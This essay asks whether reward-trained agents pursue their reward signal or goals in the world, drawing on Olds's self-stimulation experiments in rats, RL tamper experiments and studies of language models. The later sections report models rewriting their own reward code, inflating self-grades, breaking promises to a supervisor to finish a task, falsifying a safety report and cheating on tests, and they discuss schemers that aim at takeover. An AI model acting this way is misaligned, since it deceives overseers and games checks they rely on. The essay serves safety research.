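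The designer can also change what the agent comes to want, without changing the reward, by changing what the agent notices just before the reward arrives. In one of Byrnes's variations, the agent writes an email and presses "send". The designers pause the agent, read and score the email, and then restart the agent, so to the agent the reward seems to arrive as it sends the email. The agent sees no reward button or approving face that it could come to want, and sending a good email simply feels satisfying.

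Even if the button is hidden, the agent may not learn the goal its designers intended. Byrnes suspects that an agent rewarded for completing tasks would learn to value seeming to complete them, and that one punished for misbehaving would learn to avoid getting caught. In the greenhouse example, a program that never sees its reward might come to want the bed to look moist to the owner.

When a reader pointed out an apparent conflict with Turner, whose robot has no interest in its button, Byrnes gave two reasons why they could both be right. First, Turner was mostly thinking about policy-gradient methods without a world model, while Byrnes has in mind planners with a learned value function. Second, Turner was denying that every agent must end up wanting the button, and Byrnes claims only that a designer who follows the instructions can produce one that does. The agents' training also differs,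 since Turner's robot learns to like tidying from rewards that directly follow it, while Byrnes's agent first learns to want button presses and then tidies to get one.

### Several motives that fit the same training

Turner and Byrnes explain goals by what was active when the reward arrived. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioural selection model, from December 2025, starts from the other end and asks which motives would lead an AI to act in ways that preserve those same motives. Their answer uses a causal graph. For an AI that writes code, and whose reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from another model, a simplified version runs:

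actions → tests passed and model's score → reward → influence in deployment → long-term results

A motive has "influence in deployment" if it still shapes what the AI does once people are using it. It fits training well if acting on it increases that influence.

Reward-seeking fits, because in this graph reward is the only route to influence. Seeking deployment also fits, since an AI that wants to be deployed must first earn reward. It may want deployment for its own sake or for some later result, such as a world with more paperclips. A combination of narrower motives can fit equally well if together they produce the highest-scoring behaviour in every situation in training. For instance, an AI could have one motive for passing tests, another for satisfying the scoring model, and a habit of closing brackets. All of these AIs could write the same code and get the same updates.

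The motive the developers intended may fit the rewards given in training less well than a desire for reward does. If one of the tests for a program is wrong, an AI that wants the program to be correct will fail that test, while an AI that wants reward will pass it.

Whether training reinforces a motive can also depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose an AI wants a high number in the log file where the developers record its reward. If its best way to raise that number is to pass more tests, training reinforces the motive. If it can edit the log, doing so raises the number but not the reward used in training, so the motive isn't reinforced.

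This supports Turner's point that selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes with it. But the model also gives a reason to expect more reward-seeking than the trash robot suggests. Narrow motives help little when training moves on to a new kind of task. If the AI has no habit that suits the task but can work out what will score well, training strengthens its general motive to score well. This happens more often when the tasks are more varied. Developers who use only a few kinds of reward may never create much of this pressure.

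Mallen and Shlegeris treat fit as one important influence among several on which motive a model ends up with. Simpler motives may be easier for a network to represent, quick habits may prevail over long chains of reasoning, and many different long-term aims would give an AI a reason to seek deployment. What a model learned before reinforcement learning also matters, partly because training can't reward a trick that the model never tries. Mallen and Shlegeris suggest distinguishing some of the candidate motives by making the AI a believable offer of high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker should accept, while an AI that wants to be deployed should refuse, because accepting might lead the developers to retrain it.

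### A planner that models its reward

When Hear This Idea's interviewers put Turner's argument to Michael Cohen, he began with the example of an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. Each game has a different aim, so the agent can't already want the right thing when it starts. To succeed, it must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of what to do. Cohen says this amounts to maximising reward, whatever one calls it, so his argument about interfering with the camera still applies.

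Cohen thinks "it just wants to win at chess" and "it believes that reward comes from winning at chess" describe the same agent. He prefers the second description because it shows that the agent needs the large initial bias that his third assumption rules out. He attributes the CoinRun failure to poor hypothesis testing. He argues that a better agent that found the coin on the left would try whichever target seemed more plausible, see what reward followed and adjust. He acknowledges that the agents in such experiments may not have been able to see their reward at test time.

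He responds to the comparison with evolution by arguing that evolution is slow and adapts only to what actually happens. Human instincts haven't adapted to sperm banks because sperm banks are recent. A reinforcement learning algorithm with a good world model could train on imagined situations of that kind before encountering a real one.

This last point is a problem for the idea that an agent stays at the button because it has never tried the wire. If the agent practises in a world model that predicts a reward of 100 for a short circuit, an imagined trial can raise its estimate from 2 to 51, just as a real one would. Byrnes's agent avoids this only if it judges imagined futures with its present value function and doesn't learn from the rewards it predicts for them. Designers could build planners either way, so we can't tell whether an agent will stay at the button just from knowing that it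 has a world model.

Cohen's argument is most convincing for agents that must keep working out what to do from feedback. It is weaker for an agent with one stable job, where a fixed habit may work as well as a theory of reward. The video-game case shows that a capable agent needs to learn from the score, but the agent could still care about something the score indicates. An employee can likewise study every hint of what the boss wants without wanting to manipulate the boss. An agent could treat reward as the thing to maximise, as evidence about some other goal, or as an event that would change its goal. Which of these it does seems to depend more on its design and training than on how clever it is.

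### No better access to reward than to soil

Training rewards the greenhouse program for the number and not for the soil, but rewarding a signal doesn't by itself make the signal the goal. This seems to greatly weaken an especially good piece of support for the first step of the hopeful argument. The CoinRun agents that chased coins and those that ran past them had the same inputs and the same reward for a coin, so any difference in their goals came from the levels they had trained on. Hiding Byrnes's button changes the agent's goal without changing how well its internal states connect to the world. Predicting what a system pursues would require knowing what accompanied reward in its training, which shortcuts it tried and which solutions it was inclined to find first.

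Lack of grounding could still limit which goals training can produce. Training can strengthen only computations that the system is able to run, so a program that doesn't represent soil can't acquire the goal of keeping soil moist. But the same limit applies to reward. In a policy-gradient method, the reward goes to the training algorithm, and the program may never receive it as an input. A program too simple to represent the soil near its probe is unlikely to represent the code that computes its reward elsewhere on the computer. It may have no goal about either, only a strong tendency to open the valve when the probe's reading is low.

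## Whether a body and its drives keep goals on the world

The greenhouse program has no body, never gets hungry and doesn't need the tomatoes to survive. A defender of the hopeful argument might think this is why its goals would be about its inputs rather than the world. An animal has to find real food to stay alive, so perhaps its body and needs direct its goals at the world. If so, animals shouldn't give up food for a signal. Evidence that they do would undercut this explanation of the argument's first step, though it wouldn't strictly refute the step itself, which is only about systems without grounding.

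### Rats at the pedal

The psychologist James Olds was passing brief currents into a rat's brain when he noticed that the rat kept returning to the place where it had received the last one, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999). In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, Olds and Milner (1954) then implanted electrodes in 15 rats and put each rat in a box with a lever it could press to switch on the current. Each test day, the lever worked for three hours and then did nothing for half an hour.

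SimpleStudy's *Olds & Milner (1954)*, a set of revision notes, reports the share of 30-second intervals in which rats pressed a lever. Four rats with electrodes in the septal area, near the front of the brain, pressed it in 75–92% of intervals when it delivered current and 6–21% when it didn't, so they wanted the current and not just something to press. The effect depended on where the electrode was. A rat with one in the caudate pressed the lever in 4% of intervals whether the current was on or off, and two rats with electrodes in part of the midbrain pressed it only when the current was off, as if they were avoiding the current.

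Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reported how often rats pressed a pedal to stimulate their own brains. A rat that got nothing for pressing did so about 25 times in the first hour and at most about five times an hour after that. With electrodes in the most effective region, the rate reached 7,000 an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

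Olds wondered whether the small box had produced a compulsion, so he put the pedal at the end of a maze. Over four days, hungry rats cut the time for their first run of the day from more than 100 seconds to 12. They hadn't yet received any current that day, so they were running toward something they remembered. In another test, rats had to cross a grid that gave them increasingly painful shocks to the feet. Well-fed rats endured far more pain to reach the current than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did to reach food.

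The word "wireheading" comes from these experiments (Majha, Sarkar and Zagami, 2019, *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents*). The rats had bodies, senses, hunger and a long evolutionary history of eating real food. On almost any theory of content, a rat is more likely than the greenhouse program to have internal states about things in the world. Yet the review *Dopamine and Beyond* reports that rats choose the stimulation over food and water.

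*Feasibility and Safety of Continuous and Chronic Bilateral Deep Brain Stimulation* recounts older experiments in which some rats starved while pressing for stimulation of a reward pathway. In the newer experiment it describes, researchers stimulated a similar pathway continuously for up to six weeks, without the rats having to do anything. The rats lost weight at first, but their weight stabilised within three weeks and then rose. The two kinds of stimulation weren't identical, but the contrast suggests that the earlier rats starved because they were busy pressing, not because the stimulation had abolished their hunger. A shortcut that an agent must operate every second may displace its other activities much more than one that runs by itself.

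*Brain Stimulation, Experience, and Behavior* reports that animals able to stimulate their own brains variously ignored, avoided or sought the stimulation. Some of Olds's rats also seemed to get enough of it. One that pressed the pedal 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session pressed it only 1,000 times in total when it had access for 24 hours. So a body doesn't reliably keep an animal's goals on the world, but not every animal with an electrode abandons the world.

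### Patients with a switch

A few people have had similar devices, usually for medical reasons. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman who could adjust the current to an electrode in her thalamus. The device was meant to treat chronic pain, but it also produced erotic sensations. At the worst times, she used it all day and neglected her hygiene and her family. She developed a sore on the finger that turned the dial, and often tampered with the device to get a stronger current. She sometimes begged others to limit her access to it, but always demanded it back soon afterwards. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the report at length.

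Her requests for help make it hard to say she had only one goal. She wanted the current, but she also seems to have wanted to live without it. Her case resembles the addictions Byrnes and Hibbard used as examples, except that she had already tried the shortcut and could still partly judge it by her other aims.

Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to "Cure" Homosexuality* describes another well-known case, from the psychiatrist Robert Heath. Heath gave a 24-year-old man in police custody a button that stimulated his septal region, as part of an attempt to change his sexual orientation. The man pressed it 900 to 1,500 times in a session and protested whenever Heath took it away. The neuropsychologist Elliot Valenstein accused Heath of lacking controls and reading what he wanted into the data, so the case is weak evidence for anything beyond the fact that the man kept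 pressing the button.

A person may press the button often without enjoying the result. Heath's earlier paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, reported that patients would stimulate some regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. Berridge and Kringelbach, in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being*, distinguish "liking", the pleasure a reward gives, from "wanting", the motivation to get it. They suspect that so-called pleasure electrodes produced mostly wanting. If they are right, the current may have made the button attractive without making anyone's experience much better. The rats and patients would still have been pursuing something other than food or company, but it would be wrong to describe them as maximising pleasure.

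### Why most people would refuse

Most people say they wouldn't want such a device, but very few have had the chance to try one. According to Byrnes, a large part of the reason is that they haven't tried it, as with addictive drugs.

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, suggests a further reason. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. Someone inside it might believe they were writing a great novel while floating in a tank. Nozick expected most readers to refuse, and argued that people want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not merely have the experience of it. Everitt and Hutter draw the comparison with artificial agents. An agent that maximises its reward would enter the machine, but one whose utility depends on the state of the world would stay out.

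If all human goals were input-directed, refusing to enter an experience machine would be a mistake, because the machine offers better inputs. But people may refuse for reasons other than caring about the world, such as worry that the machine will break down or a preference for the life they know. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested the second possibility by telling participants that they were already in such a machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. When he told them nothing about their real lives, close to half chose to stay.

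That weakens Nozick's case, since people who cared only about reality should have left. But it doesn't refute the case, because roughly half were willing to give up a familiar and pleasant life for one they knew nothing about. The most natural reading is that people have goals of both kinds and weigh them differently.

Having a body also probably isn't what makes people refuse Nozick's machine. To refuse it for his reasons, someone has to understand that writing a novel differs from seeming to write one, and judge the two futures by that difference. Hibbard's model-based agent can do this without a body, while a rat probably can't consider the question even though it has one.

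### Keeping the cursor still

According to some theories of behaviour, even the people who refuse the machine are controlling their inputs. The best known is perceptual control theory, which William Powers set out in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). Powers argued that organisms vary their actions as much as needed to keep their perceptions close to internal reference values, much as a thermostat keeps its reading close to a setting.

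A simple tracking experiment illustrates this. A person moves a handle to keep a cursor on a mark, while a computer pushes the cursor left and right by a changing amount that the person can't see separately. Let p be the cursor's perceived position, o the effect of the hand, d the computer's push and r the position the person wants. Then

p = o + d

o = G(r − p)

where G is how strongly the person responds to an error. Solving these for p gives

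p = (Gr + d) / (1 + G)

If r is 0, G is 49 and the computer pushes the cursor 10 cm to the right, the hand moves it 9.8 cm back and the cursor ends up only 0.2 cm from the mark. In experiments of this kind, the hand's movements nearly mirror the computer's pushes, with a correlation close to −1. They are hardly correlated with the cursor's small movements, although the cursor is all the person sees. Someone who tried to explain the hand's movements as responses to the cursor's would therefore find little relationship between the two.

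The experiment is good evidence that people control something, but it can't show whether they control the cursor or their perception of it, because the two always match, as in the greenhouse before the owner installs the nozzle. To separate them, an experimenter could offer glasses that always show the cursor on the mark. Many participants who wanted to do the task properly would presumably refuse to wear them. Powers could reply that people also control more abstract perceptions, such as seeing themselves as honest, which the glasses would disturb. But with enough such perceptions, Powers could describe any goal about the world as a goal about inputs, and the theory would no longer predict who will take a shortcut.

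### The dark room

Karl Friston's free-energy theory faces a similar problem. Roughly, it says that brains work to keep sensory surprise low. The surprise of an observation o, for a creature with model m, is

−log P(o | m)

so unlikely observations are the most surprising. A dark, silent room contains nothing unexpected, which raises the question of why animals don't find one and stay there. This is known as the dark-room problem.

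Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) reply in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* that surprise depends on what a creature expects. Evolution and experience have given most animals models in which they eat, move around and meet other animals. For such an animal, a long stay in a dark room would be very surprising. Suppose its model gives an empty stomach a probability of 1% and a full one 99%. The surprise is then about 6.6 bits for an empty stomach and 0.01 bits for a full one. The animal would soon have to leave the room to look for food. Only a creature whose ancestors lived in dark rooms would be likely to settle in one.

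This explains why the animal leaves, but it relies on the animal "expecting" a full stomach, where most people would say the animal wants one. A critic can object that, for any behaviour, someone could propose an expectation that makes it unsurprising. The reply also doesn't explain why an animal would refuse a fake. If a device reproduced every sensation of being well fed, the animal's observations would match its expectations just as closely as if it had eaten.

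Both theories nonetheless explain how a creature could spend its life acting on the world even if it controlled only its inputs. In ordinary life, the only easy way to stop feeling hungry is to eat. An animal can't reach into its own hypothalamus, and the signals from its stomach run through tissue it can't rewire. Its body therefore helps keep its behaviour directed at the world, but mainly by putting those signals out of reach. When Olds let rats stimulate their own brains through an electrode by pressing a pedal, hunger and a lifetime of eating real food did little to keep some of them away from the pedal.

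Even then, taking the shortcut required acting on the outside world. The rats crossed an electrified grid to get the stimulation, and Portenoy's patient tampered with her stimulator. *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry* relays an unpublished anecdote in which monkeys held their stimulation device so tightly that a mechanic had to rig up an aircraft landing-gear motor to pull it away.

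### A hunger that an agent can reset

Designers can give an artificial agent something like hunger and make the signal easy for it to reach. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tried this in DoorKey, a simple grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Reaching the goal earned up to 1 point, with more for getting there sooner.

The agents also had three needs, to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need, written h, started at 0.5, grew slightly at every step and fell when the agent did the relevant thing. The agent's total drive was

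D = h₁² + h₂² + h₃²

and at each step it earned a reward equal to the fall in D. If D rose, the reward was negative. Since D started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and couldn't go below zero, no agent could earn more than 0.75 from its needs in one attempt at the task, however often it let them build up and relieved them again.

In half of the main DoorKey runs, Metoyer added a tamper action that set all three needs to zero. The agents could use it at any time without penalty.

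| Task | Runs solved without the tamper action | Runs solved with it |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 71 of 80 | 2 of 80 |
| A second task with a key, a locked door and a ball | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The needs helped unless the agent could reset them without a penalty. In one DoorKey setting, agents solved the task in 11 of 20 runs with the task reward alone, in 20 of 20 with needs added, and in 1 of 20 with both needs and the tamper action. When agents lost 0.1 points for each use of the tamper action, they again solved the task in 20 of 20 runs.

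The reward favoured reaching the goal over only resetting needs. An attempt that failed to reach the goal could earn at most 0.75, whereas one that used the tamper action once or twice and then reached the goal could earn at least 1.46 on every layout Metoyer checked. The trained agents earned about 0.7, and their choices remained close to random. With seven actions available, a random agent would tamper on 14% of steps, and the trained agents did so on 6% to 27%, depending on the setting. Their tampering therefore doesn't show that they preferred resetting their needs to doing the task, as some rats preferred the pedal to food.

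So these agents failed to learn the task, which is different from learning to pursue their own satisfaction. Metoyer tentatively suggests that even a nearly random agent takes the tamper action often enough to keep its needs low, and that these frequent small rewards drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal, but the study didn't test this. Whatever the cause, a drive that had guided agents to the task stopped doing so once they could relieve it directly. The rats seem a poor comparison because they became single-minded, which the agents never did.

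Metoyer uses biology only to motivate the experiment, and the agent's simulated needs differ from hunger in two relevant ways. A rat that silences its hunger will still eventually die without food. The agent's needs were only numbers, so resetting them left no other need unmet. A rat also descends from animals whose hunger led them to eat, while Metoyer chose which needs the agent had and how fast they grew.

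Metoyer's reward is the reduction of a drive, but motivation in animals may not work this way. Olds thought the self-stimulation experiments had greatly weakened the classical theory that all reward is drive reduction. Strong brain stimulation was rewarding in itself, and rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus showed no sign of having had enough. An agent whose needs can be satisfied therefore models at most part of a rat's motivation.

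### Grounding and the direction of goals

Simulated agents can also take a shortcut competently. In experiments by Majha and colleagues, agents that planned ahead in a grid world could step on a tile that replaced their reward with an enormous number. Those that planned far enough ahead consistently stepped on it. None of the agents had contact with anything outside the simulation, and their designers had built them to maximise reward.

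If grounding determined whether a goal is about inputs or the world, only two of the four cells below would contain clear cases. The rats belong in a third. The first step of the hopeful argument holds only if the fourth cell, at the bottom right, is empty, and the evidence from animals can't establish that.

| | Input-directed goal | World-directed goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | Olds's rats, which crossed a painful grid for a current in the brain | People who refuse the experience machine because they want to do things and not just seem to |
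| **Not grounded** | Majha and colleagues' agents, which stepped on a tile to replace their reward | Open question: could a text-only language model pursue moist soil if its word "soil" had no connection with soil? |

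## What language models trained by reinforcement pursue

Language models are the best available test of whether a system that knows the world mainly through text can pursue anything beyond its inputs. They first learn to predict text, and many are then trained by reinforcement on tasks such as programming. A programming task involves a chain of four things: what the user needs, whether the code works, a grader's verdict, and a reward number. The grader may be a set of automatic tests or another model that reads the answer. A model could pursue any link in this chain, and as in the greenhouse, the links usually rise and fall together.

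In 2024, Denison and colleagues trained language models on tasks that the models could game in increasingly serious ways. In a small share of later trials, the models rewrote the code that computed their own reward, which nobody had trained them to do.

### Models that grade themselves

Africa and Ting (2026) let language models set their own reward in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* They trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to classify film reviews, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. In one condition, the model answered and then graded its answer between 0 and 1, and that grade became its reward. In a second condition, which they call "honest", the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure of accuracy. In a control condition, the model did the tasks without grading itself.

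An agent that maximised this reward would always give the top grade. Suppose the top grade always earns 1, and honest grades earn at most r on average, where r is below 1. If γ is the discount on later rewards, giving the top grade every time earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ). Grading honestly once and then giving the top grade forever earns at most r + γ/(1 − γ) on average. The difference is at least 1 − r for any γ. If honest grades earn 0.2 on average, grading honestly once lowers the expected total by 0.8.

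The trained models moved in that direction. On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed around 0.05, compared with 0.20 in the control group. The average grade exceeded the average accuracy by as much as 0.92, but the gap was also about 0.55 in the honest condition, so the models greatly overrated their summaries even when high grades didn't raise their reward. On film reviews, grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.20 when they set the reward, and the gap was close to zero or negative when they didn't. Mistral inflated its arithmetic grades but still got 75% of the answers right.

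The models could have learned to do this without any concept of reward. Africa and Ting used a policy-gradient method, which makes a generous grade more likely the next time, however good or bad the summary is. The models didn't have to tamper with anything, because the experimenters had already connected the grade to the reward. The experiment is good evidence that training strengthens an easy shortcut a model already takes, but weak evidence that either model wanted reward.

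*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) reports a broader effect, in which reinforcement learning can make an agent chase a payoff it can see, such as a balance or a score, at the expense of its real task. The agent did this even in domains it hadn't trained on. A displayed score is part of the agent's input, so this comes close to the input-directed goal that the first step of the hopeful argument predicts. But the agent acquired the tendency through training, so the result doesn't show that systems without grounding would have it by default.

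### Two copies with opposite beliefs

In ordinary programming tasks, the model doesn't set its own reward and may never see a score. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, studied models in this position with their two-copy test, which they call contrastive synthetic document finetuning.

The researchers began with choices that make no difference to whether a program works. In Python, for example, a programmer can build a list with a compact expression (a list comprehension) or with a longer for-loop. The researchers had a language model write thousands of news articles, memos and academic papers about an invented world in which graders reward comprehensions and users prefer for-loops. They trained one copy of the model under test on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy trained on about 9,200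 documents, or 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words). The documents described what graders and users wanted but never how AI models behaved, so that the copies couldn't simply imitate an example.

Let G be the grader, D the other party and f a feature such as list comprehensions. R is the share of answers that have the feature. The grader gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers the opposite) − R(G prefers the opposite, D prefers f)

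Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%. The gap is then 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that sided with users would have a negative gap, and one that ignored both parties would have a gap near zero.

A rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further, so the researchers mostly report the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate p with ln(p/(1 − p)). The gap in the example becomes about 2.2. On this scale, the gap between 90% and 98% is 1.7, while the gap between 46% and 54% is only 0.3.

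The experiment sets two parties against each other to rule out the possibility that a model is inferring one party's wishes from the other's. In an early version, the documents described only one party at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that a fictional European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using comprehensions.

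Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would take much less work, and it sometimes produces striking results. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a model that was asked for a random odd number. What looked like stray metadata in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

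The researchers chose that example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Comparing models through prompts also proved unreliable, because a capable model may suspect a test. When the user's message stated the conflict, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 favoured the grader by 19 and 40 points in two comparisons. Adding one line that encouraged it to think about the evaluation changed these gaps to −9 and −5.

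### From early to late in training

Højmark and colleagues applied the document method to four checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different points in its training. All four came from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model only for capabilities, with no safety training, so the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The team tested three features of coding style and every pairing of four parties (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law), which required 36 finetuned copies of each checkpoint. Each copy did 14 kinds of coding task, with about 300 samples of each.

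The grader's advantage over each other party, averaged over the 14 tasks, grew between the earliest and latest checkpoints (the estimated probability of an increase rounds to 100%). The gaps among the other parties changed much less. Training therefore did more than make the model more responsive to any authority it had read about.

The gap clearly grew on short Python problems, but on a set of ordinary programming exercises the probability that it had grown was only 60% to 81%, depending on which party the grader was compared with. On coding tasks that included an ethical dilemma, the grader's advantage over users probably shrank. The researchers don't know why the results differed across tasks, but they suggest that some tasks may bring out less reward-seeking, or that the models may recall the documents less often on those tasks.

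Better recall may explain part of why later checkpoints followed the grader more, but probably not all of it. When the checkpoints mentioned the documents in their reasoning, they almost always mentioned the grader, and later checkpoints did so more often. When the researchers kept only the samples in which the model recalled the preferences correctly, the average gap still grew, with a probability of at least 99.7%. But this left very few samples from the earliest checkpoint, at most 1.1% on each of ten tasks.

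The most worrying result comes from a test of honesty in which the model needs a restricted editing tool to finish a program. To get access, it has to promise a supervisor that it will never use the tool. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing tasks at all costs and a leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

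| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that valued honesty for its own sake would have kept its promise in both conditions. The late checkpoint usually kept it only when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and in that case it kept it even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. Before reading any of the documents, it already broke the promise about as often as the 87% in the table, so it seems to have been acting all along as if graders reward finished work. A second test, in which the model could falsify an airline's safety report, also showed a small gap between the conditions early in training and a large one late.

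These results all come from one training run, and mostly from short programming tasks. The researchers trained only one copy for each combination of beliefs. When they repeated one setting five times with a smaller model, the rates differed by only 4 to 6 points, but the five sets of documents overlapped heavily. Finetuning might also have changed the copies in ways unrelated to their beliefs about graders.

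### Models with known aims

To check that the measurement gives the right answer when the answer is known, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with publicly available weights, each to please a different party: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, each version sided with the party it had learned to please. The version trained to please the grader favoured it over users by 81 points. On the other three tasks, however, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader. Training had reduced the original model's preference for the grader but not reversed it.

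Another check used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks where they learned to cheat by changing the tests. In the comparison of comprehensions and for-loops, this training raised the average grader gap from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. Redwood had independently formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b developed a stronger tendency to cheat.

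The documents never mentioned changing tests, and list comprehensions don't help a model cheat, so the larger gaps suggest that the models had learned something more general than a particular trick. The original gpt-oss-120b also had a gap of 33 points, so a model can favour the grader without anyone deliberately training it to cheat.

### Awareness of graders in newer models

Developers have also checked their models' reasoning and internal activity for signs that the models are aware of a grader. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (its report on testing the model) describes a monitor that detected this awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes.

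Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covers awareness of graders in more detail. Anthropic used a tool to translate the model's internal activity into short English descriptions at 50 random points in each transcript from a set of coding environments. Anthropic distinguished "nominal" awareness, where the model only represents that a grader exists, from "exploitative" awareness, where it considers how to satisfy one. Most of the awareness was nominal, and the models almost never expressed it in words. Both kinds were more common in environments that Anthropic had classed as easier to exploit, and increased there during training.

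The translation tool can make things up, so Anthropic checked its results with a second method, which broadly agreed. The measurements also came from a version of the model that differed in important ways from the released one. Højmark and colleagues add that suppressing the model's representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Anthropic describes these effects as mostly superficial habits of communication and sees no reason to think they significantly harmed the model's alignment.

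Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that the model mentioned being graded during training more often in agentic coding, where a model works through a task in many steps, than in environments meant to teach good behaviour. On matched coding tasks, the rate was similar to that of Claude Opus 5, an earlier model. Yet Mythos 5.1 successfully cheated in training at or near the lowest rate of any recent Claude model, so a model can evidently think about its grader fairly often without exploiting it.

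Awareness of a grader is therefore only weak evidence about what a model pursues. The contrastive experiment is stronger evidence because it tests whether changing the model's belief about the grader changes its behavior.

### The grader as a middle link

In the contrastive coding tasks, the model doesn't see the grader's verdict while it works. It learned about the grader from documents it was trained on, and it writes the code it predicts the grader will reward. A model that pursued only the text it receives would have little reason to do this. Language models read their own earlier output, so it could get approving text much more easily by writing that text itself.

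The grader is in much the same position as the probe in the greenhouse, so passing the grader's checks is also a goal about the world, though a very narrow one. This goal lies between the working program that the user wants and the reward number.

The experiments don't show whether the model pursues a high reward number or only the grader's approval. Only the first goal would be input-directed. In the invented documents, the grader's verdict determines the score, so either goal would lead the model to write the same code. To tell them apart, researchers could describe a fault that gives high scores to code the grader dislikes. A model that pursued the number would write that code, and one that pursued approval would not.

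If approval is the goal and language models lack grounding, that is a problem for the first step of the hopeful argument. The models acted on the grader's preferences even though the researchers had made those preferences up and the models had learned them entirely from text.

A defender of the first step could reply that graders are a special case. Real graders' verdicts shaped the model's parameters during reinforcement learning, so the model has a causal connection to graders that it doesn't have to soil. If reference depends on causal history, as some theories hold, "grader" may be one of the best-grounded words a language model has. This would also fit Coelho Mollo and Millière's view that training on feedback can help a model's words refer to things.

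But the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership weakens this reply. In its special training, it imitated selected examples and received no verdicts from the real leadership. It still adopted whichever coding style its documents attributed to them. If that counts as having a goal about those people, a text-only model might also be able to have a goal about soil. A skeptic would probably say the model was only playing a part.

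### A habit, a role, a means or an end

The experiment rules out a fixed habit, such as always using double quotation marks, as the cause of a large grader gap, because a fixed habit would produce the same code in both copies. A more flexible habit, such as "use whatever style scores well", would produce a gap, but it is harder to distinguish from a goal. A habit would probably be tied to situations that resemble training, and the uneven growth across tasks is compatible with that. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does to some degree on a given range of tasks, not as a trait it has or lacks.

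The model might instead be playing the role of an AI that tries to please its grader, a character it could have learned from its training text. The contrastive test can't exclude this, because the researchers used role-play to make the models with known aims. They instructed gpt-oss-120b to act on behalf of one party, rewrote its reasoning so that pleasing that party looked like its own aim, and trained it on the result. They acknowledge that this probably taught surface patterns more than deep preferences, but the gaps were still large. Role-play can also have real consequences, since the supervisor is deceived either way.

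The remaining possibilities are that the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to cover both. The two kinds of model act alike as long as a grader is present and its verdict matters.

If a model seeks approval only as a means, it should stop when the grader's scores have no consequences, and the same method could in principle test this. Researchers could train one pair of copies on documents saying that developers use the scores to decide how to retrain the model, and another pair on documents saying that nobody uses the scores. If the gap between the copies vanished in the second pair, the model was probably treating approval as a means. If the gap remained, approval might be a final goal, but a flexible habit would explain the result equally well.

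## Whether wanting only inputs makes power-seeking less likely

If some AI systems do want only a high reward, then according to the second step of the hopeful argument, they would be less likely to seek power than systems with goals about the world. Ring and Orseau's survival result and Cohen's energy argument support the opposite conclusion, but both concern agents that care about reward far into the future. Developers usually score a language model on one task at a time. A model that cared only about its score on the current task would have much less use for control over anything else.

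### A goal that is cheap to grant

Alex Mallen discusses such systems in Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026). Mallen calls an AI a fitness-seeker if it mainly wants to do well in training and evaluation, or wants something closely tied to that. Reward-seekers are the best-known kind. Mallen contrasts fitness-seekers with schemers, which behave well in training to serve a long-term goal, such as a world full of paperclips.

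A schemer with that goal needs the world's resources, which people wouldn't willingly hand over. A reward-seeker needs someone to enter a high score, which takes almost no resources from its developers. It also has little reason to help other copies of itself, since their rewards add nothing to its own. Mallen expects one copy to readily inform on another if that earns it reward. An AI that doesn't care what happens after its task also has no reason to prepare for a takeover years away.

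Developers could therefore offer the AI a deal, promising it most of what it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. In the greenhouse, the owner might guarantee the program a nearly full score for each day it leaves the door and the wiring alone, and add a small bonus for moist soil.

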